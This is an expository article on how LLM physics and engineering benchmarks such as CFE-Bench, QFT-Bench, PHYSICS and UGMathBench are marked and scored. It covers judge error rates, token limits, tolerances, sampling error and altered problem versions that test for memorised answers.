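A plausible mistake on the block problem shows why extracting the final answer might help. As the gap shrinks, the puck speeds up, and the product of its speed and its distance from the wall stays roughly constant. A solver may apply this rule from the first bounce, when the puck moves at twice the block's speed. The rule isn't accurate that early, and it gives 2L√(m/M), twice the correct distance. Nearly everything else in the response would look right, including the conservation of energy, the repeated bounces and the square root. A judge comparing two long derivations could easily overlook the extra factor of 2, which is easier to notice when there is little to compare but the final answers.

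To test the method, domain experts labelled Gemini 3 Flash's responses to the 305 text-only problems as correct or incorrect. Gao and colleagues then had the same judge mark the responses in three ways. In *short-to-short* marking, it compared the extracted values with the short reference answers. In *long-to-short* marking, it compared the whole response with the short answers, and in *long-to-long* marking, it compared the whole response with the whole reference solution. The table below gives the average numbers of false positives and false negatives, and its last column gives the resulting error in the total score.

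| Marking | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives | Net shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-to-short | 98.03% | 1.25 | 4.75 | −1.1 points |
| Long-to-short | 96.72% | 8.50 | 1.50 | +2.3 points |
| Long-to-long | 89.67% | 20.50 | 11.00 | +3.1 points |

The net shift is the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, divided by 305. For long-to-long marking this is (20.5 − 11)/305, or 3.1 points. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so the total looks tolerable even though more than 10% of the verdicts are wrong. They don't cancel on individual problems, and a researcher who collected the failures to study the model's weaknesses would find that roughly one in ten was a correct response.

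Replacing the full reference solution with short answers removed most of the false negatives and more than half of the false positives. Gao and colleagues suggest that a judge given two long texts may be swayed by correct intermediate steps, fluent writing, or a superficial resemblance between the response and the solution. Extracting the values first removed most of the remaining false positives but raised the false negatives from 1.5 to 4.75, perhaps partly because the judge has to strip units from numbers during extraction. An answer of 8,000 mW could then be compared as 8,000 against a reference of 8 and marked wrong.

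A net shift in score measured on one solver doesn't carry over to another. Short-to-short marking marked 179 of Gemini 3 Flash's 305 responses correct. If these are the responses that the experts labelled, about 182 were truly correct and 123 wrong. In that case, long-to-long marking passed about 17% of the wrong responses and failed about 6% of the correct ones. At those rates, a weak solver that got 10% of the problems right would score about 24%, because the judge would have many more wrong responses to pass. With short-to-short marking, it would score about 11%.

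The experiment used one solver and one small judge model, and a stronger judge might be less easily misled. It also measured only how well each method reproduced the experts' labels. If the experts relied on the reference solutions, an error in a solution would have misled them too. With those limits in mind, marking accounts for little of CFE-Bench's difficulty, since short-to-short marking lowered the score by only about one point for a model that missed more than 40% of the text problems.

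### Two judges that read more

The QFT-Bench judge is given the full reference solution and the solver's full solution, which is close to the arrangement that did worst in CFE-Bench. Yet when three specialists in quantum field theory checked 60 responses, they agreed with the judge, Opus 5, on all but one (98%).

Opus 5 is a much larger model than the judge Gao and colleagues used. Unlike that judge, it also receives the two short answers alongside the long texts, with instructions to judge only the final answer. These instructions cover many of the forms that SymPy misses, such as renamed indices and unsimplified expressions, and some problems have extra requirements. The choice of judge matters, since GPT-5.6 agreed with the specialists on only 92% of the same responses.

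The sample is a weaker test of the judge than it sounds. It contains four responses from each of 15 models, most of them strong. Based on the models' overall scores, about 52 of the 60 responses would have been correct, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the specialists about 87% of the time. Only about eight responses could have produced a false positive. The error rates of CFE-Bench's long-to-long marking would lead to four or five disagreements in a sample this size, so a single disagreement suggests that Opus 5 is the better judge. But one disagreement in 60 is compatible with a long-run rate of up to about 9%. The sample was also drawn from responses in general. Checking only the answers that SymPy could not confirm would give a better measure of the judge's contribution to the scores.

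Zhao and colleagues chose something like long-to-short marking. Their judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, receives the question, the response without its hidden reasoning, and a list of short reference answers, each labelled with its type and the part of the question it answers. It returns a verdict on each answer. It accepts a result in unusual units or conventions if the response names the convention and the result then agrees exactly with the reference answer.

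They tested this judge on artificial responses made from the reference answers, some unchanged and others with a doubled value, two swapped parts or a similar fault. It gave the right verdict on 202 of the 204 answers tested. Both errors were on text answers that hedged between a right and a wrong alternative. But the correct answers were copies of the reference or numbers shifted by 0.5%, so the test provides little evidence about whether the judge recognises a correct formula in an unfamiliar form.

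GLM-5.3-Flash and a second judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both marked 476 real answers from Qwen3.5-9B. They disagreed on 31 answers, and GLM-5.3-Flash was more lenient on 29 of those. Four human reviewers, who did not know which judge was which, sided with GLM-5.3-Flash 27 times, so most of its apparent leniency was justified. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so they missed any mistakes that both judges made.

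GLM-5.3-Flash was also one of the 53 models on the leaderboard. Switching between two capable judges changed its score on the test problems without figures by about five points, from 85.5% when it marked its own responses to 80.6% when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash marked them. Favouritism could explain the gap, but so could strict marking by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had also been too strict with Qwen3.5-9B.

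### Correct physics in the wrong form

Marking rules must also define what counts as the final answer. Liu and colleagues end each problem with an instruction to box the answer, and they mark only what is in the box. Sonnet 5 found both solutions to one problem, φ = 0 and φ = −m/λ, but did not box them and received no mark. PHYSICS has a rule against hedging. In one problem, Qwen3.5-9B correctly calculated the smallest momentum of a neutrino as about 10 keV/c, but it failed because it gave its final answer as approximately zero "or 10 keV/c".

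Such rules stop a solver from listing several candidates and getting the mark for whichever is right, but they also mean that an answer can be marked wrong when its physics is correct. Of 173 wrong answers from Qwen3.5-9B that Zhao and colleagues analysed, 28 contained correct physics in an unacceptable form. In QFT-Bench, failures to give the requested answer in the requested form made up 31.5% of the errors of the higher-scoring half of the models. This category includes responses that broke off early or answered a slightly different question. These failures have little effect on those models' scores because the models fail so few problems, but they make a list of the models' errors a poor guide to what physics the models don't know.

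### Counting problems or counting answers

Once a judge has marked each quantity separately, the benchmark builders still have to combine the verdicts. Suppose every problem asks for three quantities and a solver gets each of them right 90% of the time. Its variable accuracy is 90%. Its question accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed:

- If the errors are independent, all three quantities are right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of problems.
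- If the solver always gets all three right or all three wrong, question accuracy is 90%.
- If no problem ever contains more than one error, the errors spoil 30% of the problems and question accuracy is 70%.

In the resistor problem, a wrong current usually makes the voltage and power wrong too, so errors tend to occur together. Errors are closer to independent in problems with unrelated parts.

Zhao and colleagues also report a third figure, which pools the answers from all problems and so gives more weight to problems with more parts. If a test has two problems, and a solver misses the one that asks for a single quantity but gets all four quantities right in the other, question accuracy and variable accuracy are both 50%, but the pooled figure is 80%.

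The gap between question accuracy and variable accuracy is largest for models in the middle of the range. On the PHYSICS test problems without figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% on question accuracy and 94.6% on variable accuracy, while the much weaker Ministral 3 14B scored 32.4% and 48.2%. A model with low question accuracy can thus still get nearly half of the requested results right.

Question accuracy is also more sensitive to false negatives than to false positives. If a judge wrongly rejects each correct quantity with an independent probability of 2%, a flawless solver will score 94.1% on problems with three quantities. Wrongly accepting one quantity, however, changes a problem's result only if every other quantity is accepted too.

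The number of answers per problem can change which subject looks hardest. Across the 53 models in PHYSICS, average question accuracy is lowest in quantum mechanics, at 25.7%. But quantum mechanics problems require 2.91 answers on average, and no other subject averages more than 2.41. When Zhao and colleagues pooled the individual answers, the models got 43.6% right in quantum mechanics, compared with 38.8% in electromagnetism and 39.3% in classical mechanics.

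## How test settings and sample size change the score

In February 2026, Gao and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a fast Google model, scored 58.69% on the text problems of CFE-Bench, which covers ordinary coursework. In October, Liu and colleagues reported that the same model scored 98.7% on QFT-Bench, though most people would have expected it to score lower there than on coursework, because the QFT-Bench problems range from hard graduate exercises to early research in quantum field theory.

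The tests differ in more than their subject. Limits on length are counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| | CFE-Bench | QFT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 16,000 tokens of thinking, then an unlimited answer | 65,536 tokens of output |
| Needed for a mark | Every requested quantity | A correct boxed answer, usually one formula |
| Wording | Course problems, cleaned and reviewed | New or rewritten problems, revised after a trial with a model |
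| Marking | A small model compares extracted values with short answers | SymPy, then Claude Opus 5 with the full solution |
| Errors in the answer key | Rate unknown | Rate unknown |

No controlled comparison has tested these differences one at a time, so the cause of the 40-point gap is not settled. The published scores do limit how much some of the differences can explain. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's variable accuracy on the CFE-Bench text problems is 66.02%, so requiring every quantity to be right lowers its score by about seven points. Marking errors lower it by only about one more. On QFT-Bench, SymPy alone confirmed 80.0% of the model's answers, so a lenient judge could have added at most 19 points.

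The cap on thinking can't be the whole explanation either. Llama 4 Maverick has no separate thinking phase, yet it scored 19.67% on the CFE-Bench text problems and 74.7% on QFT-Bench. The remaining possible explanations are the wording, the answer keys and the problems themselves. Physicists found defects in 18 of 100 UGPhysics questions. A similar defect rate in CFE-Bench would explain a good part of the gap, but they did not audit that benchmark.

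### The CFE-Bench leaderboard

These were the main CFE-Bench scores in February 2026, as question accuracy, next to the QFT-Bench scores of the models that took both tests:

| Model | CFE-Bench text (305) | CFE-Bench image (144) | CFE-Bench all (449) | QFT-Bench (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.92% | 48.61% | 59.69% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.69% | 48.61% | 55.46% | 98.7% |
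| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 58.03% | 48.61% | 55.01% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.15% | 43.75% | 48.78% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.79% | 36.81% | 47.66% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.52% | 45.14% | 47.44% | 92.0% |
| Grok 4 | 47.54% | 29.17% | 41.65% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.67% | 9.72% | 16.48% | 74.7% |

All eight models that took both tests, including three that are not in the table, scored 28 to 55 points higher on QFT-Bench. The gap therefore has little to do with Gemini in particular.

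CFE-Bench scores for later models do not seem to be public, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what models could do at the end of 2026. On QFT-Bench, scores rose from 78.7% for GPT-5.2 to 100% for GPT-6.1-Sol, released nine months later.

### Token limits

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and a token limit can stop it partway. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) describes the effect with three quantities: the share ρ of responses that the limit cuts short, the accuracy *a* of the responses that finish, and the accuracy *b* of those that don't. Overall accuracy is then

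accuracy = (1 − ρ)*a* + ρ*b*.

In one test on GSM8K's school word problems, the model's thinking and answer shared a 512-token limit. Responses that finished within the limit were correct 99.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for those that were cut off. At those rates, overall accuracy would be 85.6% if the limit cut off a fifth of the responses. Part of this gap between finished and cut-off responses would exist without any limit, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

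*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) isolates the harm done by cutting responses off. Lowering the token limit for a small Qwen model from about 8,000 to 2,048 cut its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its responses hit the lower limit. Two versions that the researchers had trained to write briefly used about 2,000 tokens per problem and scored 61.0% and 62.3%. Most of the problems the original model could solve evidently need no more than about 2,000 tokens, but the model loses the mark when the limit cuts off a longer solution.

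Raising the token limit stops improving results beyond a certain point. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved the results on 197 of 512 questions and harmed none. In a separate test with 1,319 questions, going from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens corrected no answers and made one wrong.

Harder problems raise that point. The four reasoning models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) hit the 32,768-token limit in about 7% to 11% of their attempts at AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but in under 1% of attempts at the easier MATH-500. CFE-Bench allowed half as many tokens for thinking. However, a model that hit that cap could still write an answer based on its unfinished reasoning, and Gao and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

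### Reasoning effort

Many models also have an effort setting that affects how long they think. Raising it can greatly improve scores on hard problems. In DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's score on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of very hard competition problems, rose from 25.3% to 65.6% with more effort. Its scores barely changed on tests where they were already near the maximum.

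More effort can also lower scores. *CaveBench* (2026) has 200 six-step questions about images of physics experiments. Switching from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Results for single experiments varied even more. Sol improved from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on a photoelastic experiment, in which polarised light makes stress visible. Each of these single-experiment scores is based on only ten questions, so the fall is a difference of two questions.

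Extra thinking helps less when a model habitually leaves out a step. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested models on calculations that medical physicists do by hand, such as working out how long a radiotherapy machine should run to deliver a prescribed dose. Some of these need a correction for distance, because radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the correction in 19 of 20 such problems, and still omitted it in 14 of 20 at high effort.

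### The required answer format

QFT-Bench gives no mark for a correct answer outside the answer box. *ThermoQA* (Düzkar, 2026), a set of 293 engineering thermodynamics problems, is more lenient. Its prompt asks for answers in the form "symbol = value unit". A pattern-matching program and a small language model each extract the values, and the score uses whichever extraction is correct. This keeps models from losing marks over layout, but it can only raise scores, and it may credit a value that a model wrote down in passing and later rejected.

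A careless format rule can fail correct answers without anyone noticing. The configuration printed in *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a test of nuclear science, tells models to give a number without reasoning and ends the response at the first full stop. If the software treats a decimal point as a full stop, it cuts an answer of 0.45 to 0, which is marked wrong. It would also cut 3.14 to 3, but that still passes because the benchmark accepts answers within 15%.

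Prompt wording seems to matter less. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) found little correlation between phrasing and performance on 50 undergraduate thermodynamics questions. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, also had little effect in tests on *QCBench*, a set of 350 quantitative chemistry problems (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025). o4-mini scored between 51.6% and 52.0% at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

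### Numerical tolerance

Benchmarks differ widely in how close a numerical answer must be to the correct value. *ABench-Physics* (2025) accepts a relative error of 1%, ThermoQA usually 2% and NuclearQAv2 15%. Nusrat set a separate tolerance for each type of calculation, from 0.5% to 2%. Sonnet 5.5's most consistent mistake, leaving out the distance correction, changes the result by 3.0% in one example from the benchmark. The 1% tolerance catches this mistake, but a 5% tolerance would have missed it.

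How much a looser tolerance raises the overall score depends on how far off the wrong answers are. When Xie and colleagues relaxed the permitted error, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from about 33% to 66%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from about 17% to 43%. Many of the answers first marked wrong must have been close to the reference. By contrast, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that multiplying every tolerance by up to five never reversed the order of two models, and that no model gained more than four problems.

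A fixed margin, such as ±0.5, is harder to get right than a percentage. ThermoQA accepts an answer that is within either 2% or 0.5 of the reference. Düzkar noticed that this rule accepted badly wrong efficiencies, which lie between 0 and 1, and reduced the margin for dimensionless quantities to 0.02. But the published rule still appears to apply the 0.5 margin to specific volume, the volume of a kilogram of fluid. Steam at 5 MPa and 400 °C has a specific volume of about 0.058 cubic metres per kilogram, so an answer eight times too large would pass.

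### Access to tools

Tolerance also affects comparisons between models with and without tools. *WirelessBench* (2026), a test on wireless networks, compares GPT-4o with a system that uses tools to check its calculations. Under the normal tolerances, the tool-using system scored 84.64% and GPT-4o scored 68.00%. When the researchers tightened the tolerance to 0.1%, the gap grew from 17 points to 27, because GPT-4o had given more answers that were close but not exact.

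Letting a model run code can reduce its arithmetic errors without raising its total score much. In *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems* (Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues, 2025), experts marked the work of models from 2024 and earlier like exam scripts and classified each half-point deduction. On the nine harder problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could run Python, had 5 and 1 deductions for numerical errors, while Llama 3.1 and Le Chat, which could not, had 23 and 31. Yet Le Chat's average score of 51.9% was between GPT-4's 47.5% and GPT-4o's 55.2%, because all four models lost far more marks by making wrong assumptions and misunderstanding the problem.

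The models in that study differ in many ways besides access to Python. *PLE* (2026) held the model constant and varied the agent software, the program through which a model runs commands and uses tools. On 85 engineering tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored from 17.8% to 28.2% depending on the software, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed between 47.3% and 50.6%. Neither study isolates the effect of tools, because neither compares the same model on the same coursework with and without them.

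Tool access can also change which skill a problem tests. ThermoQA takes its reference values for water from CoolProp, a program that computes the properties of fluids, while the models have to recall or estimate them. For water at 402 °C and 25.3 MPa, one model interpolated between remembered values and got an enthalpy (a measure of energy content) of 1,887 kJ/kg, but the correct value is 2,585.8 kJ/kg. With CoolProp, a model could solve the problem in one line of code, so the problem would no longer test its memory of steam tables.

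### Sampling error

Even with identical settings, a score depends on which problems the builders happened to include. Suppose the problems are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The *standard error* of an accuracy score, roughly its typical distance from the accuracy on the whole pool, is then

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of problems. For the leading CFE-Bench score, 59.69% of 449 problems, this gives √(0.5969 × 0.4031/449) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 55.2% to 64.2%. Real benchmarks are not random samples, so this is only a rough guide. But on the 305 text problems, the standard error for Gemini 3 Flash Preview is 2.8 points, far too small to explain a gap of 40.

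The formula breaks down near 100%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 74 of the 75 QFT-Bench problems, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval from 96.1% to an impossible 101.3%. For GPT-6.1-Sol, which solved all 75, the standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. A *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the true accuracy instead of the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

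[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If a model solves 74 of 75 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 92.8% to 99.8%. If it solves all 75, the interval is 95.1% to 100%. These intervals overlap so much that a one-problem difference between two models is no evidence that one is better.

Faults in the test also affect the results more when scores are close to 100%. The four best models in MedPhysBench scored between 99.3% and 100% on calculations, with nine answers marked wrong in total. Four of those answers followed the official guidance on radiation shielding, but the questions had misstated that guidance or left a point unspecified.

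Scores for small categories are even less reliable. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made only one error on QFT-Bench, but it was in renormalization, a category with six problems, so its score there fell to 83.3%. The Wilson interval for five correct out of six is 44% to 97%. Nine of the twelve models that scored above 95% overall also missed exactly one renormalization problem. If they all missed the same one, the apparent common weakness in renormalization may be due to a single hard or faulty problem.

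### Repeated runs

A model can give different answers to the same problem because it picks its tokens partly at random. When Loubet and colleagues gave o1-preview the same thermodynamics problem three times in 2024, it earned 0.5, 4.5 and 3 of the 4.5 available points.

Averaging several runs reduces this kind of variation but not the kind that comes from the choice of problems. Let *V* be the variance, across problems, of the model's chance of success, and let *W* be the average variance between runs on the same problem. With *k* runs of each problem, the standard error is

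SE = √((*V* + *W*/*k*)/*n*).

Two models could both average 60% on 449 problems, one by solving the same 60% of them on every run and the other by having a 60% chance on each problem. After one run, the standard error is 2.3 points for both. After four runs, it is still 2.3 points for the first model but falls to 1.2 for the second.

Düzkar ran every model three times. GPT-5.4 averaged 89.7% on the 82 problems about complete thermodynamic cycles, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 points. That precision applies only to those 82 problems. As an estimate of how GPT-5.4 would score on similar problems, the average could have a standard error as high as 3.4 points. Düzkar's significance tests found differences in 13 of 15 pairs of models on this part of the benchmark, but they use only the variation between runs, so their results are also limited to these problems.

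The score also depends on how researchers combine the runs. A model with a 60% chance of solving each problem scores about 60% if they average the runs, 97% if one success in four attempts is enough, and 13% if all four must succeed.

### Comparing models on the same problems

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 268 CFE-Bench problems and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 249, a difference of 4.2 points. If the models had taken separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference would be 3.3 points and the lead could easily be chance. But they worked on the same problems, and those that both solved or both missed don't help to separate them. What matters is the number that only the first model solved, *b*, and the number that only the second solved, *c*. The standard error of the difference is then

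SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

If the first model solves 29 problems that the second misses (*b*), and the second solves 10 that the first misses (*c*), the standard error is 1.4 points. A lead of 4.2 points is then strong evidence that the first model is better on problems like these. If *b* is 69 and *c* is 50, the lead is the same, but the standard error is 2.4 points, which is too large to establish which model is better. The CFE-Bench leaderboard lists only totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

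The same method works for two settings of one model. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), the model Inkling solved 21 questions only at medium effort and five only at low effort, a net gain of 16 from raising the effort. If effort made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 400 comparisons, so the improvement is probably real. The five losses are harder to interpret because, although Inkling failed them in all four attempts at medium effort, a model with a 25% chance of solving a question will fail four times in a row 32% of the time.

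## Altered versions that test for memorised answers

A correct answer may also come from memory, because published course problems and their solutions can end up in a model's training data. Problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*, a standard first-year textbook, are especially likely to be there. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (Bralin and Rebello, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 1,203 of the book's end-of-chapter problems, five times each, and the model was right about 90% of the time.

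That figure can't show how much o4-mini had memorised, but the model scored 96% on the problems without images and only 79% on those with them. A model that recognised a problem by its wording and recalled the answer would hardly need the image, so o4-mini had probably not memorised the answers to many of the image problems.

Course websites often keep problems and solutions in separate files, which makes it harder for a model to learn them as exact pairs, as *QuantumBench* (2025) points out. The paper also tested models on a Japanese translation, found very similar scores, and concluded that the models were not merely recalling answers. This evidence is weak, because a model may be able to use in Japanese what it learned in English.

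### Remembering an answer and knowing a method

In the resistor problem, a 12-volt source drives a 4-ohm and a 2-ohm resistor in series, and the 2-ohm resistor absorbs 8 watts. If a tester raises the source to 18 volts, the current becomes 3 amperes and the 2-ohm resistor absorbs 18 watts.

A model that has memorised the original answer will still give 8 watts. Its mark on the original problem was misleading, because the model could get it without knowing anything about circuits. A model that remembers the worked solution can replace 12 with 18 and get the new answer right. A model that has seen hundreds of other series circuits, but never this problem, can also get it right. Courses train students to use both methods, so these models' marks overstate their ability only if someone takes them as evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems.

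Familiarity with the methods a test uses can raise a model's score even if no test question has leaked. In *TIRE*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) extracted formulas from existing physics problems, including those in SCIBENCH, and used them to generate training problems with new numbers and scenarios. They left the original questions out of the training data. On SCIBENCH's physics problems, three models trained this way scored 2.4 to 5.6 points higher than when trained on the best of five rival datasets of the same size. On three benchmarks that had supplied no formulas, the average lead over the strongest rival was a smaller 1.7 to 3.3 points.

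### Three versions of every problem

Many universities already give each student different numbers in the same problem to prevent copying. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *UGMathBench* from 5,062 undergraduate mathematics problems in their university's online homework system. The problems cover 16 subjects, and each has three randomised versions. They left out problems with fixed numbers or images. On a sample of 100 problems, students had averaged 56.5% on their first attempt and 96.1% on their last.

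The benchmark has three main measures. *Average accuracy* is the mean of the scores on the three versions. *Effective accuracy* is the share of problems that a model solves in all three versions. The *reasoning gap* is average accuracy minus effective accuracy. Here is an invented result for ten problems:

| Problem | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right |
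| 6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Solved** | **7** | **7** | **7** |

The model gives 21 correct answers out of 30, so its average accuracy is 70%. Problems 1 to 5 are the only ones it solves in every version, so its effective accuracy is 50% and the gap is 20 points. Testing the model on any single version would have given a score of 70% without revealing this inconsistency.

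These are some of the published results, for models from 2024:

| Model | Average accuracy | Effective accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.00% | 56.30% | 11.70 |
| GPT-4o | 60.37% | 49.94% | 10.43 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.47% | 37.00% | 12.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.55% | 8.91% | 7.64 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5.80% | 1.96% | 3.85 |

Of the five models, DeepSeek-MoE-16B has the smallest gap but is the least consistent. Its gap could not have exceeded 5.8 points because it answered so few questions correctly. Xu and colleagues therefore also divide the gap by effective accuracy, which gives about 21% for o1-mini and 197% for DeepSeek-MoE-16B.

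Developers do not always report the gap between accuracy and effective accuracy. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which introduces the Ling 2.0 models, lists UGMathBench accuracies from 67.27% to 74.95% for its largest model and four rivals, all run with little or no separate thinking. Without effective accuracy, these figures are no more useful for detecting memorisation than scores on an ordinary fixed test.

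### Why a gap is not proof of memorisation

If the answers to one version had leaked, a model should do better on that version than on the other two. A model that had memorised the answers to 20% of version 1 and solved 68% of all other problems would score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.68 = 74.4% on version 1 and 68% on the others. On the three versions, o1-mini scored 68.02%, 67.95% and 68.04%, so there is no sign that one version had leaked more than another, yet the gap is still 11.7 points.

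Xu and colleagues also deliberately created a leak by training Llama 3 8B on part of one version, mixed with other mathematics data. The gap grew from 3.43 to 4.64 points as they raised the leaked share from 5% to 20%. The gap therefore responds to memorisation, but in this experiment the effect was much smaller than the gaps of most models with no known leak.

Ordinary slips are a more likely cause of most of the gap. In a sample of 100 problems that o1-mini failed in at least one version, calculation errors were the most common kind of mistake. The model failed 56 of these problems in all three versions and solved the other 44 in one or two. In a long calculation, the model can easily make a slip in one version and not in another.

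The gap therefore includes the same kind of chance variation that appears when a model attempts one problem several times. Suppose model A's success depends on the numbers in the problem, so that it always solves versions 1 and 2 and never solves version 3, while model B has a two-thirds chance on every version. Both average 67%. If each model attempts each version once, A gets some right and some wrong, and so does B two-thirds of the time. Five attempts at each version would usually tell them apart, because A would solve the versions 5, 5 and 0 times, while B would typically solve each of them three or four times.

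*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) splits the variance of results on programming tasks into variance between versions and variance between runs of the same version. It shows that, for a fixed number of runs, running many versions once each gives the most precise estimate of average performance. But researchers who want to measure the two parts separately need to run at least some versions more than once.

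Xu and colleagues ran each version once at temperature 0, so a model always picked its most likely token. Repeating a run at that setting would produce nearly the same text, which would make the model look more reliable than it is. The comparison needs repeated runs at a normal temperature.

*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses a program to search for altered questions that make a model fail. As a control, the researchers gave the model the original question the same number of times. Repeating the original produced some failures, but the altered questions produced more in every setting. When the researchers ran the altered questions that had caused failures five more times, the models still failed at a high rate, so chance alone does not explain those failures.

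### Altered physics and engineering problems

*ABench-Physics* includes 100 physics problems with three numerical variants each. A model gets credit for a problem's variants only if it solves all three. Under this rule, o3 scored 51%, compared with 79% on the original problems. The average drop across 15 models was 22.5 points, which *ABench-Physics* attributes to superficial pattern matching.

However, the comparison changes the scoring rule along with the numbers. A model that was equally good at every version would still score lower when it had to solve three instead of one. As a rough guide, GPT-4o scored 59.92% on the first version of each UGMathBench problem and 49.94% when it had to solve all three, a drop of 10 points. An earlier release of GPT-4o fell from 59% to 39% on the physics problems, so the stricter rule may account for about half of that drop. Memorised originals could explain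 some of the rest, but so could awkward numbers, faulty variants or the small sample. Reviewers had also reworded the originals to reduce their overlap with public text, which makes memorisation a less obvious explanation. It would be fairer to compare average accuracy over the variants, but the published table doesn't include it.

Other researchers change the presentation too. *EngiBench* (2025) alters either the numbers or the wording of engineering problems. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (Culleton and Chang, 2026) turned 25 text problems in statics into diagrams, then changed the forces, moments and distances in them. ChatGPT-5 solved all 25 text problems, 17 of the diagrams and 15 of the diagrams with new values.

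ChatGPT got a perfect score on the text problems partly because it had written them itself and the researchers were looking for ones it could solve. The last drop, from 17 to 15, is too small to show memorisation. On multi-step problems, the score rose from four to six out of ten when the values changed. The larger drop came with the diagrams. Culleton and Chang blame multi-step reasoning more than image recognition, but the model had solved the same multi-step problems as text, so reading the diagrams, or using what it read, must have been at least part of the difficulty.

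Another option is to change what the problem asks for. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of the given numbers, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. Reversed, the resistor problem would give the power as 8 watts and ask for the source voltage. The solver has to work backwards, and repeating the memorised answer earns no mark because it is already in the question. But a reversed problem may have more than one solution. If it hides the 2-ohm resistance instead of the voltage, both 2 ohms and 8 ohms fit, since an 8-ohm resistor would carry 1 ampere and also absorb 8 watts. *ReverseMath* therefore has a model check that each new problem has only one answer.

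After any of these changes, a model can still use the physics it learned from textbooks. For that reason, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) rejects numerical variants as a test of whether a model "does physics" and uses three invented worlds with different physical laws, where a remembered method is of little help. But coursework teaches the real laws, so a poor result in an invented world doesn't make a good coursework score misleading.

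### Recent and private problems

Researchers can also use problems that appeared after a model's training instead of altering old ones. The FlagEval team did so with its 41 questions from 2025 course pages. GPT-5 averaged 76.2% on them at medium effort. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 100%, though exposure to the questions might have helped by then. The *FlagEval Findings Report* says the team saw similar progress on a newer set of prompts, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

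A recent course page may contain old problems too, so the search would count a ten-year-old exercise on a 2025 problem sheet as new. A lower score on recent problems also does not prove that a model had memorised the old ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that models did worse on competition problems published after their training data ended. The paper says the older problems may have leaked into the training data, or the models may have had difficulty with new kinds of problem.

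Some benchmark builders keep their test questions private. Developers then have to submit their models' answers to whoever holds the key, which Xu and colleagues consider slow and unhelpful for studying errors. Mistakes in a private answer key are also harder to find. The physicists who audited UGPhysics could find its defects only because they had access to the questions and reference answers. Xu and colleagues chose to publish their answers and planned to release new versions once leading open models approached the maximum score. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists the last update as 26 February 2025. Models trained since then may have had all three versions in their training data, in which case high effective accuracy would no longer rule out memorised answers.

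### When new numbers change the problem

An altered version is a fair test only if it is as hard as the original. *MemoReason* (2026) objects that in earlier tests comparing real material with invented material, a lower score on the invented material may reflect harder questions rather than a lack of memorised material. For physics teaching, *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) says a new version should test the same concepts by a similar method, have a different scenario and physically reasonable new numbers, and be solvable as written.

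A small change in a number can change the formula needed to solve a problem. Take a circuit with a 1-henry coil, a 0.01-farad capacitor and a resistor in series. With a 30-ohm resistor, the capacitor discharges without oscillating, but with a 10-ohm resistor the current oscillates as it dies away, and the solution needs a different formula. The boundary is at 20 ohms. A program that picks resistances at random would produce both kinds of problem and label them as versions of the same one.

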